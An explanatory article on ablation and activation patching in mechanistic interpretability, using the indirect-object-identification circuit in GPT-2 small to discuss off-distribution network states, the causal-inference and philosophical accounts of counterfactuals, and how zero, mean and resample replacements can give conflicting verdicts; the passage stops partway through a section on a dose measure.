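# Ablation, activation patching and unnatural network states: when an intervention shows what would have happened otherwise

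## How ablation and activation patching work

Ablation and activation patching are experiments used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A researcher runs a network on some input, overwrites part of its internal state partway through, lets the computation finish, and compares the output with that of an unmodified run. If the output changes, the overwritten part had a causal effect on it. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, describe this procedure as the one basic experiment that much of the field relies on.

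Ablation overwrites a component's activation so that it no longer carries information about the current input. Activation patching, which some papers call an interchange intervention, overwrites an activation with its value from another run. The two overlap, because a value from an unrelated input also removes the information about the current one. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) treats patching as a kind of ablation.

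### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then combines information from them according to those weights. Researchers say a head "attends to" a word when the word has a large weight. The MLP, which is made of simple units called neurons, transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

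The usual picture of how these parts connect comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the token's own vector. Every head and every MLP takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is therefore just a sum:

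$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the total output of the heads in layer $k$, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the probabilities for the next token.

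The additive form makes the experiments easy, because a researcher can replace one head's term in the sum with another vector and leave the other terms at that layer unchanged. But every later component takes the altered sum as input, so the measured effect of changing one head includes the resulting changes in later layers.

An activation is any intermediate number or vector that the network computes, such as the value of a neuron, the output of a head, or the whole residual stream at some layer. The site is the layer and token position at which a researcher intervenes. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit more formally as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, with components (or features within them) as nodes and flows of information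 as edges.

### The running example

The most studied circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences like this one: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They scored the model by its logit difference:

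$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John})$$

The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this type, and the correct name scored higher than the other one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", since the ratio of the two probabilities is $e^{\mathrm{LD}}$. A component that raises both names' scores by the same amount, for example because a name should come next, leaves the difference unchanged.

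Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the Name Mover Heads' attention to "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. The circuit's other four groups of heads are smaller or push against the correct answer.

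To test this account, they ablated every attention head outside the circuit. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from its original 3.56, so the circuit alone kept 87% of it. This kind of score is called faithfulness, and it measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated.

### Three forward passes

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a patching experiment as three runs of the network.

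1. The clean run processes the ordinary prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and stores the activations.
2. The corrupted run processes a prompt with one thing changed: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John".
3. The patched run processes the corrupted prompt again, but at the chosen site the researcher writes in the activation from the clean run. Everything after that point recomputes from the altered state.

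In this version the clean run is the source run, from which the activation comes, and the corrupted run is the base run, which the researcher alters. Repeating the third step for every head in turn gives a map of which heads matter. Zhang and Nanda put the result on a common scale:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

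A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 means that it brought back the clean behaviour completely.

A patch can score 0.5 on this scale without restoring anything. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" produces another valid IOI sentence with the roles exchanged, so on average the logit difference goes from 3.56 to about −3.56. A patch that brings it back up to 1.78 scores 0.75. But if a patch disrupts the computation so much that the model has no preference between the names, the logit difference is 0 and the patch scores 0.5. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns about this kind of false positive and advises checking the two logits individually.

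Miller and colleagues write such interventions in the notation of causal inference. With a prime marking the replacement value,

$$M(x \mid do(a = a'))$$

stands for the output of model $M$ on input $x$ when a researcher sets activation $a$ to the value $a'$ and the rest of the network runs as usual. If $a(x)$ is the value that the activation takes on input $x$ without interference, the patched run above is $M(x_{\text{corrupted}} \mid do(a = a(x_{\text{clean}})))$. The "do" separates setting a value from merely observing it. On inputs where $a$ happens to equal $a'$ of its own accord, many other activations will differ as well, and nobody could tell which of them produced the output. Setting $a$ by hand changes only $a$ and what depends on it.

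### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The patch can also go from the corrupted run into the clean one. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, shows whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run (noising) shows whether the original activation was necessary to maintain it.

Restoring a component and corrupting it can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it matters. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third component needs both inputs to be right, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either input is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A alone does nothing because B is still right. A researcher who ran only one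 of the two tests would therefore miss both A and B in one of these networks.

Patching and ablation can also disagree outside logic gates. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified single-block model, that sufficiency under patching and necessity under ablation depend on generally unrelated quantities, and that neither bounds the other without further assumptions. In some of the cases it constructs, patching any single component flips the output, but ablating a single component never does.

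An activation can also be sufficient to restore the clean output without being where the model computed it. A late activation already contains the results of everything upstream, so restoring it restores those results too. For example, a researcher who copies the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer recovers the clean output exactly but learns nothing about where the computation happened. Both tests trace only what differs between the two prompts. A component that detects that the next word should be a name behaves the same way in both of the sentences above, so patching between them won't find it, even if the model depends on it heavily.

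Two kinds of patching are meant to show that a whole circuit is enough to produce the behavior being studied. Researchers can run the clean prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or run the corrupted prompt and restore everything inside it. Miller and colleagues point out that the two aren't equivalent, because in the second, clean information can leave the circuit's components and travel through connections that the circuit doesn't include.

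### What replaces the original value

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so an ablation has to write something in its place. Zero ablation writes zeros. Mean ablation writes the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation writes the component's activation on a different input, which is the same operation as patching from a corrupted run. Noise replacement adds random numbers, usually to the token vectors at the start of the network, and uses the resulting activations. For an optimised constant, the researcher searches for the fixed value that distorts the output least.

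The effect of a mean ablation depends on which sentences are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged activations over sentences with three unrelated names, such as one in which Gary and Nora go to the store and Naomi buys the flowers. This average preserves information about the sentence's grammar but not about a name occurring twice. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved both, since a name occurs twice in every one of them, and the "ablated" heads would still have supplied part of the answer.

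### States the network never produces

The natural distribution is the collection of internal states a network produces when it processes ordinary inputs and nobody intervenes. Interventions often create states outside this distribution. These off-distribution states can arise in two ways.

The simpler case is an activation set to a value outside its normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, mention patching experiments that multiply the strength of a feature by as much as 15. Setting a neuron to zero is another example if its activation is never normally near zero. Researchers can catch cases like these by recording the normal range of each activation.

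The other way is an unusual combination of values that are each normal, which checking each value's range won't detect. Grant and colleagues give a geometric example. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and its natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The source run is at (1, 0) and the base run is at (0, 1). Patching the first coordinate from source to base gives (1, 1). Each coordinate is within its natural range of −1 to 1, but the point is about 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that patching single coordinates will eventually produce such points for any shape of natural region except a box aligned with the axes. Real networks have far more than two dimensions, and it would be surprising if their natural states formed such a box.

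Something similar can happen in the IOI experiment. The patched run combines one head's output from a sentence in which John gives the drink with other activations from a sentence in which Mary does. Although the head's output comes from an ordinary sentence, it may be incompatible with the other activations, a risk that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists among the limits of patching. There may be no sentence on which the network would produce that mixture. So taking replacement values from real runs rules out strange individual vectors but doesn't guarantee a natural state.

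An unnatural state doesn't necessarily spoil an experiment. If whatever is unnatural about it doesn't affect later layers, the output will be the same as it would have been otherwise. But the output may not reveal whether this happened. Suppose that restoring a single head in the corrupted run brings back "Mary". The network may normally use that head's output to arrive at the name, or the mixed state may have triggered a computation that no ordinary sentence triggers and that also produces "Mary". Grant and colleagues observe that causal interventions assume the states they create are realistic for the network, and that researchers often leave this assumption untested. When it fails, $M(x \mid do(a = a'))$ still correctly describes what the altered network does, but it may not show what the network would have done if that component had behaved differently in normal operation.

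## Stating which counterfactual the experiment must answer

Suppose a researcher overwrites the output of one Duplicate Token Head in GPT-2 small, and the model's preference for "Mary" shrinks. The researcher could report this in at least four ways: (1) the model's function depends on the head; (2) the model uses the head on ordinary sentences; (3) changing the head is enough to control which name the model outputs; or (4) the model would not have answered "Mary" to this sentence if the head had behaved differently. These claims concern different hypothetical situations, so an altered state that is good evidence for one can be useless for another. They are easy to confuse because one experiment seems to support them all.

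### Four claims and the states they require

Dependence is the weakest of the four. It holds if there is any input $x$ and any replacement value $a'$ for which

$$M(x \mid do(a = a')) \neq M(x)$$

Any network state will do here, even one with extremely large activations. Almost every component of a transformer should pass, because its output goes into the shared residual stream, where a large enough vector will outweigh everything else. It is much harder to show that a component cannot affect the output, because an ablation with no effect shows only that this replacement value made no difference on these inputs.

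Natural use means that the variation in the head's output across ordinary sentences affects the answer, given whatever else the network computes on those sentences. Testing this directly requires an altered state that the network could have produced itself, or one that differs from such a state only in ways that don't affect later layers. Giving the head a realistic value isn't enough, because its combination with the other activations can still be unnatural.

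To claim control, a researcher has to show that for each target output $t$ there is a replacement value $a_t$ such that $M(x \mid do(a = a_t)) = t$ across the inputs where someone wants to steer the model. The experiment should test the state that the steering method will create. If the method adds a certain vector to the head's output, the experiment should add that vector too, whether or not the network would ever produce the resulting state on its own. Successful steering is only weak evidence about how the model normally picks its answer.

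The claim about a particular output concerns what would have happened on one prompt if the head had behaved differently. It has no definite meaning until the researcher says whether "behaved differently" means that the head gave no signal, its average signal, or a signal that "Mary" was the repeated name. This claim can also be false for one prompt even when the claim of natural use is true in general, for example because a backup component would have produced the same answer.

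Natural use, control and the particular claim each imply dependence, but none of them guarantees the others.

### Why an unnatural state can be legitimate

The standard theory of causation in computer science comes from Judea Pearl, and it breaks the normal course of events on purpose. A structural causal model gives each variable an equation in terms of its direct causes and some background conditions. von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, use a small example:

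$$X := U_X, \qquad Y := X + U_Y, \qquad Z := X + Y + U_Z$$

The $U$ terms are the background conditions. Suppose we observe $X = 1$, $Y = 2$ and $Z = 2$, so the background conditions were 1, 1 and −1. To find what $Z$ would have been if $Y$ had been 3, Pearl's procedure keeps these background conditions and replaces the equation for $Y$ with $Y := 3$. $X$ is still 1, and $Z$ becomes $1 + 3 - 1 = 3$.

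The resulting state violates the original equation for $Y$, under which $X = 1$ and $U_Y = 1$ give 2, so the intact system could not have reached it from those background conditions. If the only objection to an ablation is that the network's own equations would not have produced the altered state, the same objection applies to ordinary uses of the do-operator.

Cutting a variable off from its causes prevents confounding. If the background conditions in this example are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, then $Z$ averages 4.5 over the cases in which $Y$ equals 3. Setting $Y$ to 3 instead gives an average $Z$ of 3. The extra 1.5 arises because a high $Y$ usually comes with a high $X$, which raises $Z$ directly. In a network, every activation depends on the same prompt, so this kind of confounding is everywhere.

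The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation and Manipulability*, by James Woodward, gives four conditions for a proper intervention on $X$ with respect to $Y$. The intervention alone must fix the value of $X$. It must not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$, and it must not have a cause that affects $Y$ by such a route. It must also leave other causes of $Y$ unchanged, unless they lie on the path from $X$ to $Y$. Overwriting an activation with a value chosen in advance meets all four conditions. The last condition can make the network's state unnatural, because everything off the path keeps the value it had on the original prompt, whether or not that value fits the new activation.

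Woodward also doesn't require that anyone be able to carry out the intervention. His example, in a later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is the claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides. There may be no physical process that changes the moon's pull without disturbing the tides in some other way (a massive object that moved the moon could pull on the oceans too). He still accepts the causal claim, because we can use Newtonian theory to predict reliably what would follow. A neural network is a much easier case, because the researcher can overwrite the activation, and the code for the remaining layers returns an output for any vector of real numbers, up to the limits of computer arithmetic.

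The philosopher David Lewis reached a similar position in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), which discusses what would have happened if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button. Lewis imagines a world exactly like the actual one until shortly before that moment, when a "tiny miracle" occurs (perhaps a few extra neurons fire). Nixon presses the button, and events then follow the usual laws. An override has much the same form. It leaves every earlier layer unchanged, violates the normal computation once, at the site, and lets the computation proceed normally afterwards.

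Overriding an activation differs in two ways from the small miracle in Lewis's account of counterfactuals. First, Lewis allows a short transition period in which the recent past changes too. Without one, a match that lay still a foot from the striking surface right up to time $t$, and was struck at $t$, would have to travel a foot in no time. An override has no transition, and the layers just before the site still hold the values that led to the original activation. Second, Lewis's first priority is to avoid big, widespread and diverse violations of law. When Wang and colleagues tested the IOI circuit, they overwrote all 118 heads outside it at once, which is hard to call a small violation.

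Still, Pearl and Woodward seem right that $M(x \mid do(a = a'))$ is a meaningful counterfactual with a definite answer. That answer is enough for a claim about dependence, and for a claim about control if the override is the steering method. It also settles the particular claim, provided that the researcher has named the alternative and means the question in Pearl's sense. But a claim about natural use concerns what happens without an override, and an answer about an unnatural state may not carry over. Grant and colleagues similarly argue that whether an unnatural state is harmful depends on the claim it is meant to support.

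### Why it can still mislead

Training adjusts a network's weights according to its outputs on training text, so it tends to correct bad outputs from internal states that arise from this text, but not from states that never arise. The network still produces an output from a state that never arose in training, but that output may be a by-product of how the weights ended up, and another network that behaves the same on ordinary inputs might respond differently.

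This objection hardly matters for claims about dependence, since accidental dependence still counts. It matters somewhat for control, because a steering method that exploits an accidental response can work well on the inputs tested, but there's less reason to expect it to work on other inputs or after further training. The objection is serious for claims about natural use, because the measured effect may come from a response that plays no part in ordinary processing.

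A single override may also contradict the rest of the state. Suppose the researcher makes one Duplicate Token Head signal that no name has occurred before. The text still contains "John" twice, and the circuit's other Duplicate Token Heads still carry that information, so later layers receive conflicting signals. The preference for "Mary" might then fall because the model normally relies on this head or because the conflict disrupts the later computation.

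Another objection comes from work on actual causation, which concerns whether one particular event caused another. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, consider an assassin who decides not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Most people would say the antidote didn't cause the survival. But a well-known definition by Halpern and Pearl implies that it did, because it allows one to consider the contingency in which the assassin did add the poison, where the victim survives only with the antidote.

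Halpern and Hitchcock solve this by ranking possible situations by how normal they are. To show that one event caused another, a researcher points to an altered situation (a "witness") in which changing the first removes the second. Halpern and Hitchcock require the witness to be at least as normal as what actually happened. In the coffee case, the witness is less normal in one respect, because it has poison, and more normal in another, because it has no antidote. By their guidelines, this makes the witness and the actual situation incomparable, so the witness doesn't qualify and the antidote is not a cause.

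A network could contain a head whose only function is to cancel a misleading signal. On a prompt where no component writes that signal, the head does nothing useful. But if a researcher overwrites another component so that the signal appears, ablating the head will ruin the answer. It would be odd to conclude from this that the head caused the correct answer on the original prompt.

In Halpern and Hitchcock's account, the equations determine which counterfactuals are true, and the normality ranking affects only which of them count towards a verdict of causation. So their account challenges the inference from "the output would have changed" to "this component caused the output", but it doesn't show that an ablation gives a wrong answer about what the altered network does.

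Taken strictly, the requirement would disqualify many ablations. On an ordinary prompt, the network's actual state is already normal, and zeroing a head whose output is never naturally near zero makes that state less normal. Even a realistic replacement value may fail, because Halpern and Hitchcock assume that variables typically follow the structural equations, and an override violates one of them. The requirement fits much better when the original output was strange. If one component had an unusual activation and restoring its usual value removes the strange output, the altered state may well be more normal than the original.

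"Normal" can also refer to statistical frequency, moral and legal rules, or the proper functioning of a machine, all of which Halpern and Hitchcock include. Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about the cause, if one treats typical web text as normal and the other treats the developer's intended behaviour as normal.

### Changing the prompt instead of the activation

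We can also imagine that a component behaved differently because something earlier made it do so. Lewis borrows an example in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still angry. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack presumably wouldn't help. But one could also argue that Jim is too proud to ask after such a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. This second argument is called backtracking. Lewis accepts it in some contexts but thinks that people ordinarily hold the past fixed.

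von Kügelgen and colleagues give backtracking a formal definition. An override keeps the background conditions and breaks a law. A backtracking counterfactual keeps every law and changes the background conditions, preferably by as little as possible. In their example with $Y = 3$, there are now many solutions. If $U_Y$ rises from 1 to 2, then $X$ stays at 1 and $Z$ is 3, the same as with the override. If $U_X$ rises from 1 to 2 instead, then $X$ becomes 2 and $Z$ becomes 4. Splitting the change equally gives 3.5. To choose between these, one needs a measure of which changes are smaller or more likely.

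For a network, the only background condition is normally the prompt. A simple version that keeps just the closest prompt is

$$M(x^*), \quad \text{where } x^* = \arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \text{ subject to } a(x') = a'$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two prompts are. Take the familiar sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and suppose that a Duplicate Token Head at the second "John" had not signalled a repeated name.

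With an override, the researcher runs the original sentence but replaces the head's output with its output on "When Mary and John went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". "John" still occurs twice in the input, and only this head and whatever depends on it can change. With backtracking, the researcher runs the "Susan" sentence itself, so every component can respond to the new name. Neither "Mary" nor "John" is repeated in that sentence, so the model probably has little preference between them.

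Someone who patches from the "Susan" sentence already has both numbers. The patched run answers the override question, and the source run's own output answers the backtracking question if that sentence counts as the closest alternative. It might not, because changing the first "John" to "Paul" also removes the repetition. With that change, however, the main alternative to "Mary" is "Paul", so the original logit difference no longer compares the right two names.

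Backtracking and overriding agreed in one of the numerical solutions because $Y$ had its own background condition. An attention head has no such condition, so the only way to change its output without breaking the network's equations is to change the prompt, which usually changes many other activations too.

Some suppositions have no backtracking answer. In an example from von Kügelgen and colleagues, $Y := X$, so no background conditions can make the two differ. The problem is very common in networks. There are finitely many prompts up to any given length, so a head can produce only finitely many output vectors on them, and an arbitrary replacement vector $a'$ will almost never be among them. A researcher can instead look for a prompt that brings the head's output close to $a'$, but has to decide how close is enough. If no prompt brings the output close to zero, the question "what would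 the network have done if this head had output zero?" makes sense only as a question about an override.

More fundamentally, backtracking can't isolate causes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show this with three models, in which $X$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $X$, or a shared condition $U$ causes both. In all three, $X$ and $Y$ always equal $U$, so every backtracking question has the same answer. But setting $X$ directly changes $Y$ only in the first model. Similarly, a head could compute a perfect repetition signal that no later layer uses. Comparing natural prompts would show the signal and the answer changing together, just as they would if the model used the signal.

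So backtracking can't establish dependence by itself, and it helps with control only if the controller edits prompts. For the particular claim, backtracking is a different reading of the same sentence. Psychological experiments cited by von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of a supposed event, and that most don't when asked about its effects. "If the head had not fired" is therefore ambiguous enough that a paper should say which reading it intends. Testing for natural use takes something from each approach. The state should be one that ordinary processing produces, or equivalent to one for later layers, but the researcher still has to vary the component separately from everything that normally varies with it.

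### The same dispute about input features

Researchers had a very similar argument about removing parts of a model's input. To estimate how much a feature (such as a word, a pixel or a column in a table) contributes to a prediction, many methods remove it and measure how the prediction changes. The model still needs some value in the feature's place, so these methods average over possible values. Researchers disagreed about whether these should be values that usually accompany the remaining features or values drawn without regard to them.

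Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for ignoring the correlation between features. Their example has two features that are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and a model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so the second feature is irrelevant. They measure relevance by the Shapley value, which averages a feature's contribution over the different orders of adding the features. If the missing feature is sampled conditional on the other, knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so the second feature gets a relevance of $x_1/2 - 1/4$, which is never zero. If the missing feature is sampled independently of the other, the second feature gets a relevance of zero.

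Janzing and colleagues justify this in Pearl's terms. The inputs to a program are causes of its output, however the features are related in the outside world, and the researcher wants to know what happens when some of those inputs are set. But their preferred method evaluates the model on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur. This is harmless when the formula is known to be $x_1$, but less so for a trained network, because other functions fit the same data perfectly. For two of these functions, the same calculation at the input (1, 1) gives the following relevance for the second feature.

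| Model | Keeping the correlation | Breaking the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1/4 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 1/4 | 1/4 |

All three models agree on every input that occurs, so an experiment that keeps the correlation can't tell them apart, for much the same reason that backtracking can't distinguish causal structures. An experiment that breaks the correlation reveals a real difference between the functions, but the training data could not have determined which function the network learned.

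Janzing and colleagues' experiments don't test this difficulty. They used linear models, for which they could calculate each feature's correct contribution, on simulated data and smartphone recordings of human activity. Breaking the correlation gave more accurate relevance scores. But a linear model follows the same formula on inputs that never occur as on those that do, so it can't show the erratic behaviour that critics worry about.

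Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, concede that when a researcher replaces words in the input of one trained model and its confidence drops, the replacement clearly caused the drop. They still object to using such tests as explanations, because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and outputs on unfamiliar inputs depend heavily on other things, such as the random starting weights and the designer's choices.

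They illustrate this with the language model BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a special mask token leaves only the mask as input. If this input never appeared in training, the classifier could not have learned the right response to it from the data. But every explanation compares the model's output on a word with its output on the mask, so every explanation depends partly on an arbitrary number. A later layer has the same problem when it receives zeros from a head that never naturally outputs them.

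Hase and colleagues propose training models on altered inputs so that those inputs become familiar. For each training example, they add a copy with the same label but most of its words removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text classification datasets. In separate tests, it made models much more robust to missing words, by up to 22.9 points. One standard score for explanations measures how far a model's confidence falls when the words marked as important are removed. With explanations found by random search, the fall was smaller for the retrained models on every dataset in the main comparison, by as much as 24 points. This suggests that some of the apparent importance in ordinary models came from unfamiliar inputs, although the retrained models may also have learned to use the words differently.

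The two sides are largely defending different claims. Janzing and colleagues are right that breaking the correlation shows which inputs the function depends on. If a network will face strange inputs, or someone plans to steer it with them, its response to them matters even if that response came from the random seed. Hase and colleagues are concerned with what a model learned to treat as evidence, which is much closer to natural use. Their remedy is to train on the altered inputs, but as they point out when discussing earlier arguments, this produces a different model. A researcher who has to explain an existing network can't retrain it first, so they need either a replacement that keeps the network in familiar states or evidence that the unfamiliar part of the state didn't produce the effect.

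## Choosing the value that replaces the activation

A researcher who has settled on a counterfactual still has to pick a vector to write into the network. The options are easier to compare after splitting the activation into two parts. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), Park, Jeong and Kang write it as a sum:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the component's average activation over some reference set of inputs, and $\delta(x)$ is the deviation from that average on input $x$. The average carries no information about the current input, but the later layers were trained on a residual stream that always contained it, so removing it is like changing a bias term that those layers depend on.

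### Zero and the mean

Zero ablation computes

$$M(x \mid do(a = 0))$$

Zero ablation needs no reference data. It removes both the information about this input and the average that is present on every input, so if the output changes, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two losses. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments but acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the network.

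Zero would be neutral if the later layers had learned to treat it as an absence of information. Training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, can train them to do this, as Li and Janson point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). But dropout also encourages a network to spread each computation over many components, which makes it harder to tell what any one of them does. Zero is also fairly harmless when a component's activations already cluster around it. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) plotted the distributions of individual activations inside attention heads and found that most were roughly symmetric about zero. A minority were not, and one of their examples has two peaks, neither at zero.

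A researcher ablating one head also has to zero its vector before the output projection, the matrix that turns all the heads' short vectors into one combined update to the residual stream. Writing zeros after the projection deletes a slice of the combined update, to which every head contributed. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared the two methods on a copying task. Their importance scores had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five heads had no member in common.

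Mean ablation computes

$$M(x \mid do(a = \mu)), \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[a(x')]$$

Mean ablation leaves the average $\mu$ in place and removes only the variation across the reference set $\mathcal{D}$. Anything that all the inputs in $\mathcal{D}$ share stays in $\mu$, which is why Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences in which no name occurs twice.

Researchers compute the mean activation in different ways. For the IOI task, Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each token position from 20,000 prompts, which preserves information about position. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) pooled all positions in 96 IOI prompts, which removes that information. Because IOI prompts differ in length, a separate mean for the last position of the longest prompt may just be that prompt's own activation. To avoid this, Li and Janson pooled all positions beyond the length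 of the shortest prompt.

The mean $\mu$ is the constant replacement that gives the smallest squared error if the output is a linear function of the activation, with coefficients that don't depend on the activation. This justification is narrow because the rest of a transformer is usually far from linear. The mean may also be a value that the component never takes.

In some experiments, replacing activations with zeros or with their means gives similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a difference smaller than the variation between test samples. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, found a much larger difference when they trained a mask to stop GPT-2 small from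 producing toxic text while cutting as few of its 11,611 connections as possible. For a similar effect, the mask cut 12 connections with zeros and 84 with means. The two training runs weighted the toxic examples slightly differently, so the replacement value may not account for the whole difference.

### Values from other inputs

In resample ablation, the other input is drawn at random:

$$M(x \mid do(a = a(x'))), \qquad x' \sim \mathcal{D} \text{ independently of } x$$

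Using the component's activation on another input $x'$ keeps the average but replaces $\delta(x)$ with $\delta(x')$. The component does output this value on some input, which is not guaranteed for zero or the mean. The drawback is that the value contains a lot of information about the wrong input.

The damage from resampling depends on how similar the inputs are. Li and Janson compared IOI with a task called Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Greater-Than prompts all follow one template, so the word at a given position usually plays the same role in both inputs, and resampling did relatively little damage. The damage was relatively high for IOI, whose prompts follow several templates, because resampling can give later layers an activation computed at a verb in place of one computed at a name.

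*Conditional Co-Ablation* also tries random vectors that match the mean and spread of the component's activations in each dimension. It estimates each dimension separately, ignoring correlations between dimensions, so the vectors may still be unnatural.

Counterfactual-prompt ablation chooses the other input deliberately:

$$M(x \mid do(a = a(\pi(x))))$$

The function $\pi$ turns each prompt into a near-copy that lacks the information under study. For IOI, it replaces the names with random ones that don't repeat. For Greater-Than, it changes the first year to end in "01", so nearly any ending is valid. The two prompts differ in only a few words, so this method removes only the part of $\delta(x)$ that differs between them and causes fewer contradictions than a random draw.

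Researchers have to devise a suitable $\pi$ for each task, and some tasks may not have one. Li and Janson's examples include "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it by one position, so a patch would put the activation for "a" where the one for "city" should be, and every later activation would also be one position off. Reversing two steps in a set of directions or misspelling a word causes the same misalignment.

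### One component, three verdicts

These methods can give very different results. For example, suppose a component's output $a$ is 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half, and the next step computes $|a - 5|$. Without an intervention, the result is always 1.

Zero ablation raises the result from 1 to 5, which suggests that the component matters a great deal and keeps the result low. Mean ablation replaces the activation with 5 and lowers the result to 0, as though the component produced the entire result. Resampling replaces the activation with 4 or 6 and leaves the result at 1 every time, so the component seems to have no effect.

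All three calculations are correct. Replacing $a$ with zero or the mean shows that the next step depends on $a$. But $a$ only ever varies between 4 and 6, and that difference has no effect on the result. For a claim about natural use, resampling therefore gives the right answer here, and the other two methods mislead because they feed the next step a number that it never receives in natural use.

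But natural values can combine into an unnatural state, as with Grant and colleagues' disc. If we add a second component $b$ that always equals $a$, and the next step computes $|a - b|$, the result is naturally 0. Resampling $a$ alone then gives 0 half of the time and 2 the other half, when one component is 4 and the other is 6. Resampling both components from the same input brings the result back to 0.

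| Replacement for $a$ | $\lvert a - 5\rvert$, naturally 1 | $\lvert a - b\rvert$, naturally 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 4 or 6 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| Resample | 1 | 0 or 2 |

The same kind of disagreement can arise between prompts within one experiment. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true. They paired each true statement $x$ with a false one $x'$ that differs in a single fact, and looked for neurons whose activations separate the two. If $m$ is the midpoint of a neuron's two activations and $c = a(x') - a(x)$ is the contrast between them, then writing in a value $v$ has the "dose"

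$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{c}$$

A dose of 1 is the original activation, −1 is the partner's activation, and 0 is the midpoint, which favours neither verdict.

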